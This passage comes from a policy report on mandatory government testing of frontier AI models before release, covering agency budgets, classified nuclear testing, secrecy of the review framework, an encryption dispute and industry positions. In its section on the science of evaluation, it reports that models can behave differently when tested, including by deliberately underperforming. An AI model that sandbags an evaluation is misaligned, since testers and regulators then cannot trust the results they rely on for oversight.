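The three researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could weaken later audits even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell an auditor will probably say less. A testing law could reduce this risk by listing the information an auditor is entitled to, naming a secure channel for providing it, and protecting employees who use that channel. Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easier parts of OpenAI's proposal to put into law because Congress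 can copy several older statutes, but warns that it needs clear definitions of what employees may report.

### A civilian agency

CAISI is the obvious civilian candidate to run the tests, with more than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026, but it has little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the centre's real budget at about $15 million, counting a share of a loan from a federal technology fund. ABC News reported that Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the $10 million, which would be around $80 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending.

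The centre's legal position is also weak because no statute establishes it. A commerce secretary can reorganise it, as Howard Lutnick did in June 2025. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law with $20 million a year through 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said that was not enough. He offered amendments to raise the amount to $100 million and to remove a cap on hiring technical experts, but Roll Call reported that he withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

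Money would help with hiring, but perhaps not enough. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the committee in July that good testers can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants experts to join the government for limited tours of duty. Many would presumably come from the laboratories they would be testing and later return to them. Khan thinks this revolving door is nearly unavoidable and recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods. With so few laboratories, a strict recusal rule could leave the agency short of people who understand a particular model.

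The centre's independence from the White House is more doubtful than its independence from the companies. In April 2026, the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

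Critics worry that officials might now soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because an agency whose staff report to the president's advisers may get quick answers and a bigger budget but still find it hard to publish bad news about a company the president likes.

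Publication is already in dispute. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that the centre had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). NIST does list assessments of Chinese models and a November draft on testing methods among its publications. The public can therefore learn more from the centre about some Chinese models than about the newest American ones.

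The agency's mission is mixed too. The web page of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government and says its job includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The centre also leads unclassified tests for national security risks. Staff who defend a company's product abroad one week might have to call it dangerous the next. Congress could separate the two jobs when it writes the centre into law.

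### How many models the centre could test

A rough calculation shows how much the budget matters. It uses the following assumptions:

- **Releases:** about five laboratories release 24 models a year that need a full test. This extends the pace that Neil Chilson described, six models in three months.
- **Work per model:** 60 staff-weeks, made up of 24 for cyber, 20 for biology and chemistry, and 16 for safeguards and the written judgement. These figures are guesses.
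- **Cost of staff:** $350,000 a year for each employee, which is IFP's estimate for technical staff, plus about 30% for other overheads, contractors and computing, based on its ratios.
- **Available staff:** half of the employees run tests, for 44 weeks a year. Both figures are guesses. The other half write standards, build new tests and manage the agency.
- **Deadline:** 30 days, or about 4.3 weeks, with nobody on holiday.

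With a budget of $10 million, for example, the agency could afford about 22 employees, 11 of whom would run tests. Those 11 would have 484 staff-weeks a year, enough to test eight models.

| Annual budget | Employees | Full tests a year | Models it could finish in the same 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 22 | 8 | None |
| $20 million (House committee bill) | 44 | 16 | 1 |
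| $27 million (president's request for 2027) | 59 | 22 | 2 |
| $84 million (IFP's estimate of the full need) | 185 | 68 | 6 |

The last column matters more than the annual total because companies often release models close together. With $27 million, the agency could test nearly all 24 models if they arrived evenly, but if four arrived in the same month, it would miss the deadline for two.

The estimate of 60 staff-weeks may be too high for what the centre does now. If it completed its 40 evaluations between August 2024, when it signed its first agreements, and May 2026, it averaged about 23 a year. With 11 to 17 testers, it could spend only 20 to 30 staff-weeks on each. Some evaluations probably covered a single threat or relied mainly on question sets. Even at 30 staff-weeks per model, an agency with $10 million could test only 16 of the 24.

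Developers could easily pay for a larger agency. Split equally among five laboratories, $84 million is about $17 million each, or 0.3% of annual revenue for a laboratory that earns $6 billion. A fee paid to the government would also avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays an auditor it chose, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

### What happens when the agency misses its deadline

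OpenAI's proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it lacked the staff or equipment to finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan mainly objects that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to test. In the example above, an agency with $20 million that received two models in the same month would finish testing one, and the other could be released without a completed test.

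The rule would also let people weaken the testing requirement without breaking it. A developer could schedule a release it was worried about for a month when the testers were busy. If a president left posts vacant or a congressional committee cut the budget, each deadline the testers missed would exempt another model from testing.

But without the deadline, an overworked agency could again delay releases indefinitely. Khan suggests either tying the agency's funding to the number of models or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. A short screening test before the full examination would also reduce the work. If two-thirds of the models needed only ten staff-weeks each, the annual work for 24 models would fall from 1,440 staff-weeks to 640. An agency with $20 million would have enough staff for that.

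### An intelligence agency

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director already decides which models count as covered. The agency has skilled hackers, secure computers and knowledge of what foreign governments can do, so it can judge whether a model's attack would be new to a serious adversary. A civilian tester without that information might raise the alarm about a technique that foreign services have used for years.

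The testing centre has more expertise in some threats than in others. IFP expects it to work with other agencies, such as the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, to develop tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Khan warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for this kind of cooperation don't yet exist in usable form.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it gathers foreign intelligence, sometimes by exploiting software flaws. If a model finds a valuable new flaw during a test, the agency may want to keep it secret, while the software's users would want it fixed. Foreign customers may worry about what else the NSA learns from early access to a model they rely on. Anthropic has a more specific reason for caution, because the NSA belongs to the War Department, which a court found had unlawfully punished the company in 2026.

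Intelligence officials may gain influence anyway. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, according to Reuters. A civilian agency could still run the unclassified tests, deal with developers and write the final judgement, while asking intelligence staff for help with the classified parts. This would resemble the centre's present role, but it would need a firm rule about who decides when the agency and intelligence staff disagree.

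### Whether the science is good enough for law

Opponents of a legal duty can argue that the tests are too immature, and government testers have provided some of the evidence. In early 2026, NIST sought comments on draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where it wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". The first public draft of official guidance on measuring uplift did not appear until November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

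Human trials are the most direct way to measure uplift, but they need many volunteers. In the earlier example, success rose from 20% to 36% with groups of 50. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. On a much harder task, where 2% succeed unaided and 4% succeed with the model, the same chance of detection would require more than 1,100 people in each group, even though the model doubles the success rate.

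Governments most need results for the most important steps in a weapons project, but those may be the steps where almost every novice fails, which makes them the hardest to test in a trial. Nobody could recruit and supervise 2,200 people in a laboratory during a 30-day review. Testers can use fewer people if they measure how far each volunteer gets, but then they have to judge how much partial progress matters.

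Question sets such as DualChem are quicker to run, but they measure the risk of real harm less directly. A high score doesn't show whether a novice could follow the answers, obtain the materials, notice a failing reaction or avoid being poisoned.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. IFP notes that performance increasingly depends on the software around the model, so evaluators have to experiment to find the best set-up. They may also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. Pistillo and Stix (2025) explain in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* that models can behave differently when tested, including by deliberately underperforming.

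These are good reasons not to let a single score decide whether a company may sell its product. Suppose that 2 of the 24 models released in a year are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones. If the government blocked every model that failed, it would block about five a year on average, more than three of them harmless, and would still let through a dangerous one every two or three years.

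The same errors would do much less harm if the law only required developers to submit to testing. Testers would examine the five flagged models for longer, and the developers of the harmless ones would lose some time and money but not the product. The government would also see results from every covered developer, including those that would never volunteer, and testers could compare their predictions with what people later did with the models. It's hard to improve the tests without this experience.

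The sceptics still reasonably worry about false reassurance. If a company advertised that the government had tested its model, customers might assume the model was safe. The law could forbid such advertising and require testers to state what they tried, how long they spent and what they couldn't rule out.

A testing law could treat a model's success in an attack test differently from its failure. If a model breaks into a realistic practice network and a second team repeats the attack, the testers have shown that it has a dangerous ability, whatever the state of the wider science. If it fails, they have shown only that it failed with their tools in the time they had. A repeated success could therefore justify an emergency hold, but a failure shouldn't protect the developer if someone later uses the model in an attack.

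## Protecting secrets while keeping testers accountable

The people who have to accept a test result may not be allowed to see the test. The government can't freely show a developer its test questions about nuclear weapons, and the developer doesn't want its model's parameters copied onto someone else's computers. Neither wants to publish a working attack. A testing law has to protect these secrets and still let outsiders judge whether the testers are competent and fair.

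### What each side needs to hide

Officials cannot explain a test result if doing so would reveal state secrets, such as weapons designs, the hacking methods of intelligence services, or test questions based on either. If the NSA built a cyber test around a software flaw that it uses for spying, showing the developer the question would reveal the flaw. Even marks can leak information, because a developer that submits 50 answers about a weapon and sees each one marked learns which are right. Officials may therefore release only an overall result, which gives a developer whose model failed little information for fixing the model or challenging the result.

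Company secrets include a model's parameters, training methods and release date. A thief who copies the parameters has the whole product. Developers therefore hesitate to send a model to anyone whose security they can't inspect. A law that compels them to do so will meet more resistance if it doesn't assign responsibility for leaks.

Testing can itself produce dangerous information. If a model finds a new way to break into hospital software during a test, publishing the method helps attackers, but saying nothing leaves hospitals without a warning. The developer and the government may each want to decide when to disclose it.

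A law could set a different expiry date for the secrecy of each kind of information instead of sealing everything indefinitely. A warhead design can stay dangerous for decades, but a software flaw matters much less once most users have installed the fix, and a model's release date stops being secret on the day of release.

### How the nuclear tests worked

The case for classified testing is clearest for nuclear weapons. A test question precise enough to measure dangerous knowledge may contain some of it. The Atomic Energy Act also treats nuclear weapon design data as classified unless the government has declassified it. The government interprets this to apply no matter who produced the data, so a chatbot's correct answer could be classified even if the chatbot learned only from public sources.

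The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

Anthropic says NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment before the two organizations started building a safeguard. The agency then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read.

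Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that screens conversations. The agency couldn't hand over classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on made-up conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of prompts from the agency's examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which confirmed that the scores matched the correct labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

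Those figures imply that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts, that would be about 80, and even with no false alarms on those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, though a second step, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

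The NNSA's method could also work under a legal duty, because the agency kept its secrets and still gave the company's engineers information they could act on. But it took more than a year with a willing company. An agency with 30 days would need to have its questions and shareable lists ready before the model arrived. The public also learned little about the original risk, since Anthropic's announcement gives the classifier's accuracy but not the red team's findings.

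### People without clearances

Most people who build frontier models probably have no security clearance, and foreign citizens generally can't get one. Testers may therefore not be allowed to discuss a strange result with the engineer best able to explain it. A developer can set up a small cleared team, but that team will sometimes have to ask colleagues for changes without explaining why.

Private auditors would also have to wait for vetting. If it took 18 months, as it did for Anthropic, an auditor that applied in December 2026 would wait until about June 2028. Until then, it could check the unclassified tests and the company's internal controls but would have to rely on a short government statement for everything else.

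The government also decides who gets a clearance, so it has some control over who can contradict it. Stan reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the six companies' auditing deadlines. Clayton also oversees the NSA. An auditor that needed clearances to do its job might hesitate to criticise the NSA's tests.

Foreign partners would need an agreement with the United States covering the classified test material. Without one, an EU regulator might learn that a model had passed but not what the testers had asked it to do.

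### The framework that only some companies have read

The White House kept its whole review framework private in August 2026, and the need to protect weapons secrets doesn't explain why. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington on 4 August to go over it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini wrote that it was unclear whether the administration was protecting national security, avoiding comments from outside experts, or acting for some other reason.

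A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the largest of them, had already read a draft and sent joint comments. They reportedly won a concession that lets developers keep running A/B tests during development, which compare versions of a product, without government interference.

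Smaller developers have to plan around rules they haven't seen. According to press reports, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. If a start-up wants to launch a model on 1 March and raise money in April, and a 30-day review might apply, it has to finish the model by the end of January or warn investors that the launch could slip. The start-up may not know which officials to ask about the rules, while OpenAI already meets with them.

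The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which spares their developers the delay and may help them catch up. But these developers don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and some worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

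On 2 September, Allen (2026) reported in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued to enforce its public-records request for information about the framework. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to Conner.

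### How much of a review has to be secret

Officials have good reasons to hide the benchmark. As Campus Technology notes, detailed tests of offensive hacking could help attackers judge or improve their own systems. Models also learn published questions, which is why Scale keeps DualChem private. If officials published the exact passing score, a developer could aim just below it.

The reasons for secrecy don't apply to the number of days a review may last or the office that hears appeals, because a foreign hacker gains nothing from knowing either. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that secret, voluntary rules were no way to regulate such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it.

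In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and that some of its technical detail should stay secret. De Mooy proposes a compromise modeled on export controls. For decades, the government has published thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer performance, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its own assessment methods classified.

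Under this proposal, the test questions would remain classified, but officials would publish which capabilities trigger a review and what standard of evidence they apply. They would also set a maximum length for a review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Every review would end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, with written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different government authority. Officials would publish yearly figures on how many models they had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. They would also have to publish how they choose the organisations that get early access; roughly 100 organisations had it in August.

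Export controls are an imperfect precedent because hacking ability is much harder to measure than the length of an encryption key. A published description such as "can break into a company network without human help" would leave borderline cases, but developers would at least know what to test for, which most do not know now.

An understaffed agency could miss De Mooy's time limit, just as it could miss the deadline in OpenAI's proposal. De Mooy also wants prompt public notice of any restriction. Thieves could learn from that notice which unreleased model is worth stealing, so it might have to wait until the developer had secured the model. That reason for delay didn't apply in June, because Fable's customers had already lost access.

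Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. In a Center for American Progress article, Conner imagined a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested, or secretly demanding changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. He gave no example of either, but outsiders would have trouble finding one under the present rules if it existed.

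The government may already be using more power than it has admitted. In early December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime, but thought the wider cooperation between the government and the companies looked smart and proactive. The article doesn't name the models or explain what the companies could have refused. If the report is right, it is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance in July that the companies alone decide on releases.

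### The dispute over AI and encryption

Encryption protects messages and bank transfers by relying on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 2026, AI companies began finding weaknesses in some of that mathematics while testing unreleased models. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies believed they plausibly could break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

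On 2 December the NSA called for the move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, to speed up immediately. It cited recent discoveries that leading AI companies had disclosed to it (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, while cybersecurity shares rose sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was.

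The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The story relied on unnamed sources (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, adding that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

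In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to the statement, the weaknesses did not affect the federal post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention any request to pause. They defended testing models' cryptographic capabilities before release, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and cited Shafi Goldwasser in support.

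*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser argues that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause wouldn't stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser is an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

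Her argument is convincing for a weakness that a good mathematician could find with a widely available model. It is less convincing if the attack needs computing power that only a few companies have, or if an adversary is more likely to steal the American work than to repeat it. In those cases, a small, closely guarded team could gain some time, which would be valuable because replacing encryption is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer.

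The dispute also exposes a problem for mandatory testing. A model that finds a weakness in a real encryption method during a test has produced part of a real attack, whereas breaking into a practice hospital network harms nobody. A law requiring tests of encryption would have to specify whom the testers tell, how soon, and who can overrule the NSA if it wants to keep a weakness for its own use. The US government already has an interagency process for deciding whether to tell vendors about software flaws it knows of, and Congress could require something similar for findings from AI tests.

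Agreeing on public warnings in advance would also help. The NSA issued its December warning sooner than the companies expected, and the companies and the government spent the following days calming people down.

### Designs that could work

In a simple arrangement, whoever hosts the test can see the other side's secrets. If government testers use the company's servers, the model's parameters stay with the company, but the company can record every test question. If the company sends its model to a government site, the questions stay secret, but the government holds a copy of the parameters.

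Testers can avoid much of this trouble by running classified and unclassified tests separately. They could run unclassified tests on the company's premises, under a contract that forbids the company from training on the questions. Classified tests would take place in a secure room, on computers with no outside connection. Company staff would load the model, cleared testers would ask the questions, and both groups would watch the machines being erased afterwards. A log would record everyone who had access. According to Nolan, the White House framework already requires such a log.

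The largest models need a lot of specialised hardware, so a few permanent sites shared by all developers would probably be cheaper than a room at each company. A developer's staff could keep working with their own copy of the model during testing, which would remove one of the drawbacks of the present review.

The testers could then write different reports for different readers. For the model that broke into the practice hospital network on day 20, the reports might look like this:

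| Reader | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| Testing agency and cleared company staff | The questions, full transcripts and the exact flaws the model used |
| The developer's other engineers | A description of the dangerous behaviour that they are allowed to read, with invented examples for checking a fix |
| Congressional committees | The finding, the testers' confidence in it, the developer's response and any disagreement between agencies |
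| The public | The kinds of threat tested, the length of the review and the outcome, with technical details once defenders have fixed the flaws |

Five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, asked for a simpler version of this in an August letter. They requested an unclassified explanation of the framework within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Yearly totals of delayed releases would be safer to publish than monthly ones, because with about 24 models a year from five laboratories, a monthly count could easily reveal which company's model was delayed.

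Developers will also want assurance that rivals can't obtain their test files through public-records requests. The Freedom of Information Act already lets agencies withhold classified records and confidential business information, but a company may not want to depend on an official to decide what counts as confidential. Congress could write a specific exemption for parameters, training methods, transcripts and unannounced release dates. It would have to be narrow, because an exemption for all records of the testing programme could have let the government withhold even the 132 pages that Protect Democracy obtained.

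Closed briefings would let Congress question the testers about classified results. Members don't need clearances, although their aides do. But members can't repeat in public anything alarming they hear, and the agency has considerable control over what it shows them. An inspector general with cleared staff could compare the secret files with the published figures and tell Congress if they didn't match.

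De Mooy would go further and make the review programme expire, or require Congress to renew it, if the agency repeatedly failed to report. That would put pressure on an agency that wanted to keep its powers. But a president who opposed testing could use the same rule to end the programme by blocking the reports.

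## Company opposition and company support

A testing law would require companies to hand over unreleased models, wait for the results and fix any problems the testers found. Companies disagree about whether these requirements are justified, and sometimes people within the same company do too. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules in September 2026, although its president was among the largest donors to a campaign network that favors light regulation.

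### The large laboratories

Anthropic has gone furthest towards accepting outside control. Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) argued that the industry needed effective outside tests. By June 2026 the company wanted the government to have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

In the accompanying framework, Anthropic proposed that large developers test their own models, publish summaries and hire a qualified independent evaluator. A government agency could act if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or got too little access, or if the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in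 use. The framework covers biological weapons and cyberattacks but leaves out chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons.

Khan compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Anthropic published the proposal on 10 June, two days before the government barred foreigners from Fable and Mythos without following any such procedure. The proposal also suits Anthropic commercially, because the company already tests its models heavily and would have to change less than a rival that doesn't.

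OpenAI accepts mandatory testing but opposes requiring government approval of models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency to license the most capable models at a Senate hearing in May 2023. In June 2026, however, he asked members of Congress to fund testing and not to require approvals, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. OpenAI's June blueprint would require developers to publish the government's findings and their own responses, which would put some pressure on a company that ignored a bad result. But this duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the blueprint doesn't say who would decide that. With a $10 million budget, CAISI might take years to reach that point.

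By September OpenAI sounded more urgent. Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Congress should pass "mandatory, capability-based" rules before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and another on AI auditors, and said OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them. The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsements came too late to affect its votes.

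The other large developers have said less about federal testing or have spoken through lobbyists. Microsoft proposed licensing for highly capable models in 2023. Google has a testing agreement with the government and signed the September commitment, but it opposed California's S.B. 1047. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported that bill. Meta has concentrated on the states, funding a political committee with $45 million to fight what it sees as onerous AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

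### Chip makers, investors and open-weight developers

Nvidia has little direct reason to fight a pre-release test, because its customers buy their chips before a test could delay a launch. It has more to lose from export controls or limits on training. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Nvidia signed the voluntary commitment in 2026. The company also publishes open-weight models, so a broad testing law could cover it as a developer.

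The most determined opposition comes from venture capital. Andreessen Horowitz, a large investment firm, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees that set out to oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry (Fortune, 2025). The firm invests in many young companies, whose value depends on rapid growth. At events it organised in San Francisco in October 2026, founders and investors said that the government's hands-off approach would mean higher profits for companies selling AI-powered defence and security systems, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

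Open-weight developers worry that a safety law will become, in Lehane's phrase, "open-weights policy by another name". They can't control what others do with a published model, so a law that made them liable for every altered copy could stop them from publishing at all. This is a strong argument against open-ended liability, but a weaker one against testing the model once before publication, when the developer can still withhold it.

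### Start-ups, trade groups and customers

Start-ups that train large models fear the cost of a review. Those that build products on other companies' models can be left with nothing to sell if a model is suddenly withdrawn, which is why Legion LegalTech sued over the Fable ban.

Trade associations represent both kinds of company and usually ask for what most members can accept. Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance welcomed Trump's June order for its "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, reported that by the end of the month Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents some of the leading AI companies, wanted "a formal process" in place of one-off decisions.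 A formal process could still be voluntary, so neither group had endorsed mandatory testing.

Business customers may mind a delay least. Tyler Saltsman, who runs the security firm EdgeRunner AI, told TechTarget that these customers often find a short review worthwhile if it makes a product more secure or reliable. George Ng of GGWP, a content-moderation company, expected little effect on ordinary office work, which existing models already do well, but more on cybersecurity and defence. Both men sell AI products, so they are imperfect sources on what buyers think.

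### What 30 or 90 days would cost

Delay is the companies' most concrete objection, and its cost can be roughly estimated. The large laboratory from the earlier examples earns $6 billion a year. Suppose, as a guess, that it releases five models a year and that each raises revenue by 10% once on sale. The old model keeps selling during the review, so the company loses only the increase, about $1.6 million for each day a release is delayed.

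We also assume that rivals face no review and that, for every 30 days a model is late, customers who account for 1% of revenue leave for a year.

| Lost revenue | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Later sales, one release | $49 million | $148 million |
| Later sales, five releases | $247 million | $740 million |
| Customers lost to rivals, five releases | $300 million | $900 million |
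| Total for the year | $547 million (9% of revenue) | $1.64 billion (27% of revenue) |

These figures are for lost revenue. Lost profit would be smaller because running a model for customers is expensive. The figures assume that the review starts when the model is otherwise ready. If half of the review overlapped with the company's own final checks, the loss would fall by about half.

A 90-day review looks much harder to defend than a 30-day one. At five releases a year, a new model appears every 73 days, so the next one would be ready before the government finished reviewing the last. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". He was arguing for binding law, but such short gaps also make long reviews more expensive.

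More than half of the total comes from customers leaving for rivals, and most of that loss would disappear if a legal requirement delayed every American developer equally.

Companies also have a reason to pay for good testers. Under the table's assumptions, cutting ten days from each review would save this laboratory about $182 million a year, more than twice the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks the testing centre needs. A company that opposes both long reviews and fees for a larger agency is arguing against its own interest.

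### Testing the other objections

Developers fear that testers will lose a model's parameters or secrets, and the risk grows with the number of people who have access. But companies already accept some of this risk for commercial reasons. On the day Trump signed his order, Anthropic extended access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, TechTarget reported. Those partners presumably used the model on servers that Anthropic controlled, while government testers may want a version with weaker safeguards and perhaps a copy on their own machines. The objection is therefore a better argument for strict rules about where tests take place than for having no tests. Anthropic's framework would require anyone with access to a less guarded model to protect it in proportion to the harm its theft could do.

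A review could help large firms by hurting small ones more. Trevor Horwitz, a security executive at TrustNet, told TechTarget that established developers have more resources to absorb a delay. The start-up from the earlier examples earns $20 million a year and spent $400 million on training last year. At that rate, it would spend about $33 million during each month it waited to launch, more than it earns in a year.

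The usual answer is to exempt small developers. Lehane wants duties only for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories", and Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would have a similar effect. The start-up would then gain on its larger rivals, because only they would have to wait. But it would also release an untested model stronger than theirs, which would defeat the purpose of testing. A free government test with a guaranteed finishing date would cover the start-up at a lower cost, though the start-up would still lose the month.

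Incumbents can also benefit by helping to write the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on the White House framework before most smaller companies knew what it contained. An open comment period would help reduce this advantage, but an exemption based on size would not.

A month's delay for testing could lose a company customers to a Chinese rival that is only weeks behind. The delay matters much less for military use, since the government can use a model privately while it is under review.

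The companies' best-supported objection is that officials who could hold up any release could use that power to demand favours. A court found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, and the Commerce Department took away the company's newest products with a letter that no other agency had reviewed. Anthropic's framework lists several possible protections. The agency might have to sue to impose a remedy, act only on specific violations and not on its own judgement of the risk, and treat equally capable models alike.

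Declining to pass a testing law wouldn't remove the danger that officials will use their leverage over AI companies, since they did so in June without one. An AI policy adviser who works with major laboratories told Politico that the companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells", afraid that pressing the White House for answers might bring export controls on them too. That fear is also a reason to discount some of the industry's public praise for voluntary review.

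### Why a company might want a duty

Some companies would accept a federal requirement if one national rulebook replaced the many state ones. CSIS notes that the states and foreign governments disagree on key definitions and on who is covered. A developer can have to do separate legal work for each set of rules even when they all require roughly the same tests.

Mandatory testing would also protect careful companies from careless ones. Suppose one laboratory spends two months strengthening its safeguards while a competitor skips that work, launches first and wins the customers. If the competitor's model then helps someone attack a hospital, the public and Congress will probably blame the whole industry. A common minimum standard would reduce the advantage of skipping safeguards. Lehane argues that technical leadership will matter little if people don't trust AI enough to use it.

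Predictability may matter most to a company planning a launch. A company can schedule around a review that always takes 30 days more easily than one that might take two days or two months, even if the second is shorter on average. The bipartisan sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make predictability their main argument to developers. Representative Jay Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

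### California's S.B. 1047

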